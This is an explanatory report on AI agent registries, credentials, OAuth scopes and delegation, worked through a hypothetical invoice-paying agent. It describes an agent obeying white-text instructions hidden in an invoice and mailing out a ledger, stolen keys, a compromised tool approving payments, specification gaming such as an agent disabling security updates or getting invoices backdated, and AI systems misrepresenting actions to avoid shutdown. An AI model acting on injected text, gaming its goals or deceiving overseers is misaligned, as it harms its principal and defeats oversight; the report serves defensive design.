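# Verifying what an AI agent is doing, beyond its registered identity and permissions

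## AI agents, their credentials and the ways their behaviour can depart from the record

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier, while an agent can also send the reply, look up the invoice and pay it. Agents act on other people's systems, which need a way to recognise them, usually a registry. A registry entry records an agent's name, owner (the person or organisation answerable for it), cryptographic keys, address, declared abilities, permissions and current status. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends keeping such a registry and refusing access to any agent or key missing from it.

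An agent with a correct registry entry and valid credentials can still act against its owner's wishes. It may have followed instructions that a stranger hid in a document, or it may have made a mistake. Verifying an agent therefore takes several checks, each of which proves something fairly narrow.

### What an agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. The scaffold is further software that gives the model particular tools, memory and access to services. Together they run a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an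 agent.

Most agents also have a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the operator writes and the model receives before any task. Some agents have memory, a store of notes that lasts beyond a single session. The model, system prompt, tools, code and settings make up the agent's configuration, which is everything that determines, before the agent receives a task, how it will run.

*Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a model's context window as all the text it can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Tool results also go into the window, so the owner's instructions and the text of a stranger's email end up in the same place. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where an agent follows instructions placed in content it reads.

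A tool call is a single request by an agent to a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the usual sequence:

1. The application sends the model a request, along with a list of tools and the form of input that each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request, consisting of a tool's name and a set of arguments.
3. The application reads the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model.
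4. The model requests another call or finishes.

The model never runs anything itself. To make a payment, it writes a few lines of text naming a payee and an amount, and ordinary software turns them into a request to the bank. The owner can add a check before that request is sent. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead, and the owner's application usually sees what happened only afterwards.

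*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the tool call is the right unit for deciding what an agent may do. It defines a tool call as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, which includes both opening a mailbox and moving money.

### Keys, signatures, hashes, tokens and scopes

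A hash is a fixed-length number that a mathematical function computes from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash, as Red Hat's *Digital Signatures* explains, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. A hash is therefore a compact way to check that a file or system prompt has not changed.

Keys come in linked pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes how the pair is used to sign a message. The signer hashes the message and applies the private key to the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the result against a fresh hash of the message they received. According to the *digital signature* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, a valid signature gives evidence of where the data came from and that nobody has altered it. It also makes it hard for the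 signer to deny having signed. It gives no evidence that the message was sensible to send.

An access token is a string that represents an authorisation. In OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to someone's accounts, an authorisation server issues the token and the service holding the data or money checks it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) distinguishes bearer tokens, which anyone who possesses them can use, from sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the sender can also demonstrate knowledge of a secret, such as a private key. A thief who copies only a sender-constrained token therefore cannot use it.

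A scope is a kind of action that a credential permits, such as reading mail. OAuth itself defines no scopes, so the authorisation server decides what each one means, and the service receiving the token has to enforce it. The authorisation server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token. After that, the service can simply check that the token is valid. This matters for agents because a valid token is evidence of an earlier decision, which could not take account of anything the agent has read since.

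### An invoice agent

Suppose a firm registers an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent may read and send mail, read the ledger, and pay any of 200 approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros each. The registry entry names the firm as owner and lists the agent's public key and these permissions.

On an ordinary day, an invoice arrives by email and the agent makes four tool calls. It calls the mail tool, which loads the text of the invoice into its context window. It then calls the ledger tool to find the matching order, the payment tool with a supplier, an amount and a reference, and the mail tool again to send the supplier a confirmation. The agent's trace is the ordered record of its inputs, calls and results in one task.

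In this example the firm is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts in a given task. If the firm instead rented the agent from a software company, the software company would be the owner and the firm would still be the principal.

### Four questions about a running agent

A supplier, bank or auditor dealing with the invoice agent might want to know four things, and different evidence answers each of them.

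| Question | Evidence that answers it | For the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is calling? | Authentication: a signature or token that matches a registered identity | The request carries a valid signature from the agent's registered key |
| What may it do? | Scopes, and the policy behind them | The token permits a payment of 3,000 euros to this supplier |
| What is running? | Configuration attestation: signed evidence of the running configuration, compared with an approved one | The model and system prompt match the versions that the firm approved |
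| What is it doing now? | The trace, and runtime monitoring of actions as they happen | The agent has just mailed a ledger extract to an unknown address |

People often conflate a program's identity and permissions with its behaviour, probably because in conventional software the first two usually predict the third. A payroll program with the right key and permissions will most likely do payroll, but an AI agent's identity and permissions don't reliably indicate what it will do.

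Some websites now check the signatures on incoming requests against registered public keys. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a match doesn't show that a language model is involved, since a scripted program can use the same identity. A valid credential may not identify a single agent either, because several agents can share it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings.

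It is also ambiguous what "who" refers to, because the same agent design can run as many instances at once, each with its own context. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at a recent internet standards meeting discussed how OAuth identifiers have never been very precise about whether they refer to a piece of software or one running copy of it. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

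Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes identity, from authorisation, which determines whether policy, scope and delegation allow a requested action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the action it requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats reliability as a further claim that needs its own evidence, separate from any identity credential.

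Knowing what is running is also not enough to predict what the agent will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Even a perfectly repeatable model would respond to incoming mail, which no one can approve in advance.

### Five departures from the record

Behaviour can depart from the registry entry in at least five ways, and they call for different remedies.

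Someone who steals an agent's credential can act under its name while the registered agent does nothing wrong or is idle. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, this happens because organisations leave keys and tokens unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. For example, a thief could copy the invoice agent's bearer token from a log file and use it to read the firm's ledger from another machine.

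An agent's configuration can change while its name and key stay the same. The change may be hostile. The same guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. The change may also be routine maintenance, as when an engineer deletes the line in the invoice agent's system prompt about matching each invoice to an order, and nobody updates the registry.

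Injected instructions reach the agent through the material it handles in its ordinary work. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering and stress that the agent's credentials stay valid, with the token correctly signed and the model's hash still matching. For example, an invoice contains an instruction to send a copy of the ledger, written in white text on a white background, and the invoice agent mails a copy to the sender.

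An agent can make honest mistakes without any adversary being involved. Reid and colleagues list some typical failings of language models, including fabricated answers, losing track of a task over long contexts, sensitivity to small changes in wording and misplaced confidence. The invoice agent, for example, might mistake a supplier's reminder for a new invoice and pay twice.

In the last kind of departure, the agent itself pursues something nobody asked for. The guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. This is specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as worded while defeating its purpose. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown. The invoice agent would be gaming its specification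 if the firm asked it to keep the number of overdue invoices at zero and it asked suppliers to reissue their invoices with later dates.

Stronger credentials help against theft, and comparing the running configuration with the approved one can reveal a deleted line in the prompt. But the hidden white text, the double payment and the letters to suppliers all leave the key, the scopes and the configuration as the firm registered them. The firm can detect those problems only from evidence about what the agent is doing, and even that may not reveal the cause. For example, a ledger extract being sent to a stranger looks much the same whether the agent followed a hidden instruction or confused two addresses.

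### Identity as a match between declaration and behaviour

One response is to widen the word "identity" to cover behaviour. *AI Identity* (Otsuka and colleagues, April 2026) defines identity as a continuing relation between the declared agent and its observed conduct, limited by how confident an observer can be, at any given moment, that the two match. The definition has three layers. In the declaration layer, the agent or its principal states who the agent is, who authorised it and how far its authority goes. In the observation layer, outside systems record its calls, its tools and any delegation to other agents. The confidence layer reconciles the two in a probability that changes as evidence comes in.

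In ordinary security usage, identity has a much narrower meaning. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for an identity system covering both people and AI, gives a standard account: identity defines the subject, authentication determines whether the current evidence is enough to prove that identity, and authority determines what the subject may do. Identity does not cover how the subject behaves afterwards, so an employee who embezzles is still the same employee.

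When the invoice agent follows the instructions in the white text and mails out the ledger, its identity in the ordinary sense is intact, because it still has the same key, entry and owner. Under the definition in *AI Identity*, however, its identity has weakened, because its observed behaviour no longer fits the declaration.

The argument for the wider definition of identity is that the narrower one depends on something stable behind the identity, which people have and agents lack. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, prompts and credentials change, and many agents keep no memory between sessions. Otsuka and colleagues argue that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of identity, such as a token or certificate, but not the content, meaning the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next call.

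*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formalises a similar idea. It defines a coherence policy, π, which takes an agent's stated algorithmic attributes and the behavioural attributes that observers recorded over some period, and returns true or false, whereas *AI Identity* uses a sliding score. False means a "coherence failure", in which the behaviour doesn't fit the registered model configuration. Both approaches are difficult to apply because the comparison can't be more exact than the declaration. For example, "handles supplier invoices" is too general to establish whether paying a particular invoice today is consistent with it.

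A single score also doesn't show which departure has happened. The firm should revoke a stolen token, restore a changed prompt or correct a misread invoice, but it could not work out which was needed from a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. Otsuka and colleagues offer their model as a framework for research, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. The thin sense of identity is easier to use when working out what a given check proves, because we can then say without contradiction that the bank knew exactly which agent was calling and that the agent was working for somebody else.

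## What a registry entry records and what it proves

A supplier who receives a message from the invoice agent can look the agent up in a registry and find a firm's name, a public key and the status "active". What the supplier can conclude depends on who wrote each field, whether anyone checked it, and when.

### Registries, directories, certificate authorities and reputation systems

An agent registry stores records about agents. Its operator controls who may add or change a record and marks each record as active or withdrawn.

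A directory, by contrast, helps someone find an agent that can do a certain task, and it may list agents that nobody has checked. A certificate authority signs certificates that each tie a public key to a name. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), an early registry design, pairs the certificate authority with a registration authority, which checks applications, requests the certificates and manages renewal and revocation. A reputation system collects evidence of how an agent has behaved, such as completed transactions and disputes.

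*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that design, assigns these jobs to different parties. A registration authority establishes identity, outside auditors vouch for matters such as security practices, and scoring services calculate reputation from transaction records. The registration authority "does not evaluate whether the agent is well-governed or well-behaved".

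Commercial products differ in how they separate the inventory of agents from the management of their identities. Microsoft has moved its inventory of agents into a product called Agent 365, while its identity service, Entra, still issues and manages the identities. The inventory also includes agents that have no Entra identity, so an agent's presence on the list doesn't show that anyone can authenticate it.

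### The main designs in late 2026

The Agent Card is the design that requires the least of an agent's operator. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents from different organisations use to exchange tasks. The operator publishes the card as a file at a standard address on its own website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, addresses, capabilities and skills. The provider's name and a digital signature are optional, so a valid card need not identify who runs the agent.

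Developers write these cards themselves. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation lists an organisation called "A2A Samples" and a single skill, "Say hi." Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party attests to the model's origin or behaviour, so an operator can publish any card it likes. A registry that collects cards doesn't necessarily check whether they are true. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* explains that its Agent Registry validates a card's format and then indexes the skills for keyword search. An agent whose card lists invoice matching will appear in searches for that skill even if it matches invoices badly.

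Model Context Protocol (2025) runs a registry of servers that offer tools to agents, such as the invoice agent's ledger tool. It describes the entries as publishers' "self-reported information", but it does check the name. A publisher has to log in through GitHub, a code-sharing site, or prove control of a domain, and the publishing guide explains which names each proof allows. The GitHub user alice can publish io.github.alice/weather-server but can't publish under another company's domain. The registry is still in preview and leaves security scanning of the code to others. Under its moderation policy, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

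Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which is now generally available, manages agents within an organisation. An administrator creates a blueprint, which is a template for one type of agent, and the blueprint creates the agent identities. The blueprint holds the login credentials, and disabling the blueprint stops all of its agents from authenticating. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor, a person accountable for the agent. If the sponsor leaves or changes jobs, automated workflows can transfer the role to someone else.

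Other designs avoid relying on a central operator. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registries, including NANDA AgentFacts, which attaches signed credentials to claims about an agent. This lets someone other than the operator vouch for an ability, although the reader still has to judge whether the signer was in a position to know. The paper also mentions ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, as a way to store fingerprints of directory records' signatures on-chain. This makes later tampering evident but doesn't show that the original claim was true.

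*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying identities to hardware. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there. At the two strongest of its five tiers, a registrar verifies the manufacturer's evidence about a security chip or smart card. Each chip or card can only ever support one identity, so a thousand identities at those tiers require a thousand devices. Agents with an ordinary software key can join at the lowest tier.

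Drake's central record holds an agent's permanent identifier, enrolment date, status, and history of keys and hardware. By design, it omits abilities, roles, reputation and the operator's contact details, though a registrar may hold the contact details separately. The hardware tiers depend on honest registrars. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could label software keys as hardware-backed, and that the central index could not detect the fabricated evidence.

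### Enrolment, lookup, authentication and revocation in Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on internet domain names. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes its specifications as drafts under active development, with software that developers can already run. Under the April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues, a firm that hosts its invoice agent at invoices.example.com would enrol it like this:

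1. The firm sends the registration authority the domain name, a version number, at least one address where the agent accepts requests, and a certificate request containing the agent's public key.
2. The registration authority asks the firm to publish a particular value on the domain's web server or in its DNS records, which are the internet's public listings for domain names. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
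3. The registration authority obtains two certificates. One covers the domain, as for any secure website, and the other covers the agent's versioned name, ans://v1.0.0.invoices.example.com.
4. The registration authority adds a signed event to a transparency log, a record that allows additions but no deletions or changes.
5. The firm installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that point to the agent's description and its log entry.

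The registration authority never holds the agent's private key.

The log is a tree of hashes. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains, which the log's operator signs. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. In a log of a billion entries, this proof takes about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier signed root could detect the tampering.

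To look up an agent, a client queries the domain's DNS records, selects those for a protocol it supports, and takes the highest version. It then fetches the agent's description or connects directly.

When two registered agents connect, both present certificates. The supplier's agent checks the invoice agent's identity certificate and confirms that the invoice agent holds the matching private key. The invoice agent, as the client, checks the supplier's server certificate at one of three levels defined in the draft. Bronze is the ordinary certificate check that web browsers perform, Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint in the DNS records, and Gold also consults the transparency log. The levels describe what the client checked, so two clients can hold different amounts of evidence about the same agent. If the log is unreachable, the client falls back to a lower level and records the downgrade.

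The firm sends a signed request to revoke the entry. The registration authority then invalidates the certificates, logs the revocation and tells the firm which DNS records to delete. Courtney and colleagues set a target of five minutes for the revocation of an identity certificate to appear in the status services that clients check. The registration authority must also revoke an entry without a request if it detects that control of the domain has changed.

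Independent monitors compare the live DNS records and the agent's published description with the log, and aim to notice DNS changes within 24 hours. They can't revoke anything, but if enough of them report a mismatch and the registration authority confirms it, the authority publishes a reversible suppression notice, and directories that follow the log drop the agent. The monitors look for altered records, so they would miss an agent that mails out a ledger without altering any.

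How current the status is depends on how the client checks it. The draft lets an agent carry a receipt from the log with its description, and a client can verify the receipt without contacting the log. This is faster and works during an outage, but a receipt for a registration in March can't show whether the firm revoked it in June. For a large payment, a bank would do better to request the latest status.

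### The invoice agent's entry, field by field

The table shows the entry the firm might keep for the invoice agent. It combines the ANS fields with a contact, a purpose and the agent's permissions.

| Field | Who asserted it | What anyone checked, and when | How it goes stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address: invoices.example.com | The firm | The registration authority checked control of the domain at enrolment and does so again at each renewal and new version | The domain lapses or changes hands |
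| Public key | The firm | The registration authority checked at enrolment that the applicant held the private key, and each authenticated connection tests this again | Someone copies the private key |
| Version: 1.0.0 | The firm | Nobody compared it with the running software | The firm changes the model or prompt without registering a new version |
| Owner: the firm's legal name | The firm | A certificate authority may have checked company records, if the firm chose a certificate that requires this | The firm merges, changes its name or sells the agent |
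| Contact: head of accounts | The firm | Nobody | The person leaves |
| Abilities: read mail, read the ledger, pay suppliers | The firm | Software checked the format at upload | The firm adds or removes a tool |
| Purpose: "handles supplier invoices" | The firm | Nobody | The firm gives the agent other work |
| Permissions: 200 suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each | The firm | Nobody compared them with the limits that the payment service enforces | The firm changes the limits but not the entry |
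| Status: active | The registry operator | The operator updates it at registration, renewal and revocation | A thief has the key and the firm has not noticed |

The firm's control of the domain and possession of the key are verified, because the firm had to do something an impostor could not. The agent's abilities and purpose are self-declared, and no comparably simple test exists for them. Someone would have to run the agent on many invoices to find out how well it matches them to orders, and the result would apply only to the version tested.

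The transparency log can make a self-declared field look more reliable than it is. When the firm submits a description of its agent, the registration authority stores a hash of the description in the log, so anyone can later confirm that the text has not changed. This check doesn't show whether the description was accurate or exaggerated when the firm submitted it.

Even the verified fields can prove less than a reader expects. Courtney and colleagues motivate their design with the example of a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a look-alike domain and obtained a valid website certificate for it. As far as I can tell from the rules, basic ANS registration would not prevent this fraud, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain and could register an agent there.

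The payer must already know the supplier's real domain or rely on evidence about the company behind it. An ANS entry can include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for an organisation, but doesn't have to. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a paper in which GLEIF, the foundation behind these codes, treats verifiable organisational identity as critical to payments by agents.

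### Stolen keys

Suppose a thief copies the invoice agent's private key on Monday and the firm notices on Thursday. For three days the thief passes every check, because the checks establish only that the caller can use the key. After the firm revokes the entry, the thief can still deal with anyone who relies on a status check made before then. Access tokens issued before the revocation may also keep working until they expire, so Drake suggests a lifetime of about five minutes.

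A key stored in a security chip is much harder to copy. But Drake notes that malware on the agent's machine may be able to get signatures from the chip, and so act as the agent without copying the key.

The designs differ most in who can shut an identity down. Microsoft's customers can disable a blueprint, and an ANS registration authority can revoke an entry. Drake gives no registrar, registry operator or governing body the power to revoke an identity, so that none of them can erase an agent or hand its identity to someone else. Only the holder of an active key can retire the identity. If a thief takes the only device that holds the invoice agent's key, the firm cannot withdraw the identity and has to ask banks and suppliers to refuse it. This design seems poorly suited to a firm whose main worry is stopping its own agent quickly.

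### A thousand copies under one entry

At the end of the month the firm might run a thousand copies of the invoice agent, each reading different mail. One copy opens the invoice with the hidden white text. An ANS name covers a domain and a version, so copies that run at the same address share it. If they also share a key, the entry can't help the firm find the copy that sent the ledger, and the firm can't revoke that copy without revoking all the others.

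The firm could give each copy its own identity. A Microsoft blueprint can create many identities, but someone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably request tokens for all of them. Otsuka and colleagues also describe workload identity, in which every running process receives its own short-lived certificate. These certificates can distinguish thousands of identically configured copies running at the same time.

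In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which separates AI agents into persistent units with coherent goals. Thin identification works even when a thousand copies share one entry, because they all lead back to the firm. Thick identification is harder. In the paper's opening story, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and consults models from other companies, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one actor or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need an answer, because it will have to penalize agents directly where holding humans liable is not enough. A firm that only wants to know which copy sent the ledger can give each copy a serial number.

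### Agents that nobody registered

An employee might install an agent on a laptop and log it in with their own password. The agent would not appear in any registry, so the firm would have to search its devices, networks and cloud accounts to find it. Microsoft's Agent 365 shows which devices are running OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and a synchronisation feature in preview imports agents from Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Registered agents can also be missing from the inventory. Microsoft warns that some older blueprints may not appear until someone registers them there.

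The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to refuse any agent without an entry works only if a service can tell that the caller is an agent. The laptop agent, for example, uses an employee's login. Activity logs may not show which callers are agents either, because Microsoft records requests from an agent's user account as user requests. An administrator has to compare them with the sign-in logs to find out which accounts belong to agents.

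Reliable figures on the size of the problem are scarce. Otsuka and colleagues cite the Gravitee survey, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it has an interest in the result. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human one. That count includes all automated accounts, and it is unclear what share belongs to AI agents. Neither figure measures how many agents are missing from inventories. A survey would struggle to measure this because respondents can count only the agents they know about.

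### An entry older than the model

Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that quietly updates its agent's model after the agent passes a security audit. The certificate stays valid and the agent keeps answering, but the audit no longer applies to the model now running.

Their remedy is to require a new version number, registration and identity certificate for every change to the software. GoDaddy, a domain company that operates ANS, writes that the certificate lets agents distinguish trusted versions of the code from compromised ones. This holds only if the operator reports its changes. Under the April draft, the operator chooses the version number in the certificate, and the monitors compare DNS records and published descriptions but don't check the running code. If an engineer deletes the line about matching invoices to orders and registers nothing, the agent keeps presenting a valid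 certificate for version 1.0.0. Courtney and colleagues leave evidence about the running software to future work.

Even when a firm honestly reports a new version, a faulty old version can remain valid for some time unless the firm revokes it sooner. The draft keeps both versions active and sets no deadline for retiring the old one, while GoDaddy describes a grace period of 24 to 72 hours before automatic revocation.

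### The case for registries

When an agent does something harmful, somebody has to find out whose it is and stop it. A supplier who unexpectedly receives a ledger extract can use the registry to contact the firm. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identification to the know-your-customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people so that investigators can detect fraud and money laundering. Without such a link, a court could not decide whether anyone was liable.

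A registry also gives the firm one place to act. Microsoft advertises that disabling a blueprint instantly shuts down all the agents that depend on it. This could matter a great deal if an attacker had found a document that hijacks every copy of the invoice agent, because without an inventory the firm would first have to find the copies and work out which keys they used. The inventory also helps the firm identify which of its agents have access to a widely used tool when researchers discover a flaw in it. A transparency log allows an investigator to establish which version the firm had registered on the day of a payment, even if the firm would prefer to claim otherwise.

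These benefits are considerable, and none depends on being able to predict an agent's behavior from its entry. Microsoft compares an agent's ID to the identification number a manufacturer stamps on a car. The number helps police trace the car after a crash, but it doesn't show how someone is driving it.

### What follows from a valid entry about present behaviour

Suppose the firm enrolled the invoice agent in March, and a bank authenticates it at 15:00 on a day in November. If every check succeeds, the bank can infer the following:

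- When the registration authority last checked, whoever applied for the entry controlled the domain.
- At 15:00, the caller could use the registered private key.
- At the time of the bank's latest status check, the registry showed no revocation.

The bank also knows which firm is listed in the entry as the agent's owner, though this is only as reliable as the check on that field. It can't infer from the entry whether the agent is doing what the firm wants.

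Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *V* be the event that the entry is valid, *H* that the agent is following hidden instructions, and *N* that it is working normally. Then

P(*H* | *V*) / P(*N* | *V*) = [P(*H*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*V* | *H*) / P(*V* | *N*)]

Instructions hidden in an invoice as white text don't change the domain, key or status in the agent's registry entry. The entry is about as likely to be valid whether or not the agent is following those instructions, so learning that it is valid barely changes the odds that the agent is following them.

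Registered agents may still behave better on average, since owners who can be traced have more reason to take care. That would justify a lower initial estimate of risk, but the estimate would be the same just before the agent opens the invoice and just after. The status field is the only part of the entry that can change because of misconduct, and it changes only after somebody notices the problem and has the entry revoked.

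## Permission to act and the purpose of an act

After authenticating the invoice agent, the bank checks authorisation by comparing the requested payment with the scopes in the agent's token and with the bank's own policy. This shows whether the firm has permitted payments of this kind, but not whether this payment is part of today's work or whether the firm would want it.

### Scope, task and wishes

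Let *S* be the set of actions that the agent's credentials permit, and *T* the set of actions that its current task requires. *T* must lie within *S* for the agent to finish the task. The remainder, *S* \ *T* (*S* minus *T*), leaves room for misuse because it contains every action that the agent could take with valid credentials but that nobody has asked for. A thief with the agent's token, a stranger who hides instructions in an invoice, and an agent that misreads its mail can all cause actions in this set, and all of these actions will pass the permission check.

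The invoice agent may pay each of 200 suppliers up to 5,000 euros, so one round of payments could total 1,000,000 euros. Its task today is to pay three invoices, for 4,900, 1,600 and 900 euros. They total 7,400 euros, less than one percent of what the scope allows in one round. The scope also allows a second round the same afternoon, because it limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. Preventing a second round would require a rule that takes earlier payments into account.

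An ordinary OAuth scope would be wider still. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that OAuth grants permission for an operator, such as "transfer", not an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". They argue that finer scopes can't fix this, because every combination of payee and amount would need its own scope, and some amounts aren't known until the task is under way, as when a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance. They also distinguish a spending limit from an instruction. If a policy caps payments at $500 and the user asks for a payment of $100, the agent has no authority to pay $499.

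Suppose that the next morning a supplier sends the 4,900-euro invoice again under a new number. The firm paid this bill the day before and owes nothing. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under 5,000 euros, so the bank accepts the payment. The firm's standing instruction is to pay each invoice that matches an order, as this one does. Read literally, the instruction covers this payment, so it is in *T* as well as *S*.

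Therefore, neither the scope nor the task's wording fully captures what the principal wants. The firm could add "unless we have already paid it" to the instruction. That would deal with this invoice, but not with one for goods that never arrived.

### The confused deputy

Misuse of a valid permission is much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its directory, SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

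Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not indicate which one it was relying on when it wrote to a file. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. Someone who lacks a certain authority can induce the program to use its own authority instead.

Tymshare's engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would write the output using only that capability.

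The invoice agent is a deputy of the same kind. A supplier has no right to read the firm's ledger but can email the agent to ask for it, and the agent has permission both to read the ledger and to send mail. Surapani and colleagues likewise describe injected instructions as untrusted content that borrows the human user's authority. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth doesn't prevent this, because a valid token with the right scopes doesn't show the service whose text prompted the request.

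Capabilities probably help less with agents than they did with compilers. A programmer could decide in advance which capability the compiler should use for each file, but a language model makes that choice during the task, with the supplier's text in its context window. The firm could still give the agent a reference to the one order that matches the invoice, instead of access to the whole ledger, so that a deceived agent could leak only that order.

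### Passing authority from agent to agent

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents, which need some authority of their own. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes two ways to arrange this. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so whoever receives it can't tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both, with the user in a field called "sub" and the agent acting for them in a field called "act".

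The agent gets an on-behalf-of token by presenting the user's token and its own credential to the authorisation server, which checks both and issues the new token. The bank can then apply stricter limits to the agent than to the head of accounts, and the firm can later tell which of them made a payment.

Each hand-over should only ever narrow the scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) writes the rule as

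*S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the agent at step *i* and ⊓ means what the two scopes have in common. Each agent gets only those permissions that its predecessor held and that its own role also allows. It follows that the last agent in the chain can't have a permission that the first person lacked. Infrastructure does the calculation, so an agent has no say in its own scope. The OAuth standard doesn't impose this rule, and merely suggests using scopes to reduce the potential for abuse.

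Suppose the head of accounts asks the invoice agent to pay the day's three invoices. The invoice agent passes them to a matching agent run by an outside software company. The matching agent passes each approved payment to a payment agent at a payment provider, which sends the request to the bank.

| Hand-over | What the delegator means to allow | Scope written in the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of accounts to invoice agent | Payments to 200 suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each | suppliers-pay-5000 |
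| Invoice agent to matching agent | Three payments totalling 7,400 euros | payables-standard |
| Matching agent to payment agent | One payment of 1,600 euros | transfer |

The intended limits narrow at every step, but the bank sees only the last token. Three organisations named these scopes separately, so the bank cannot tell whether "transfer" covers less than "payables-standard". If "transfer" has no upper limit, the chain has widened the authority even though every token is valid. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) calls this translation loss. In its example, permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the token is valid, so none of the systems enforces the original limit to one summary and one recipient.

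Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons why services can't yet enforce narrowing over several hops. No widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that a recipient can verify, and services share no vocabulary for comparing scopes. A common vocabulary may be hard to create, because *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds that each domain still has its own way of ordering scopes from narrower to broader.

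A token may list earlier agents in nested "act" fields, but the bank can't rely on that list, because Jones and colleagues call these fields "informational only" and forbid services to use them in access decisions. Revocation is also unreliable. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the payment agent's token may keep working after the firm cancels the invoice agent's.

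Several drafts submitted to the IETF try to make the whole delegation chain verifiable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) proposes that each agent sign its own step. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) is meant to let any service confirm, without contacting an authorisation server, that no hop carries more authority than the one before.

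*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how a verifier can check a chain of delegated tokens. The verifier starts from the last token and works back towards the first. At each hop, it checks the delegator's signature, confirms that the token's limits are no wider than its parent's, and looks for a revocation. It then checks the signature on the original token. If any hop fails, the whole chain is invalid.

A payment can still be wrong even if the chain passes all these checks. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of the request's content from their specification.

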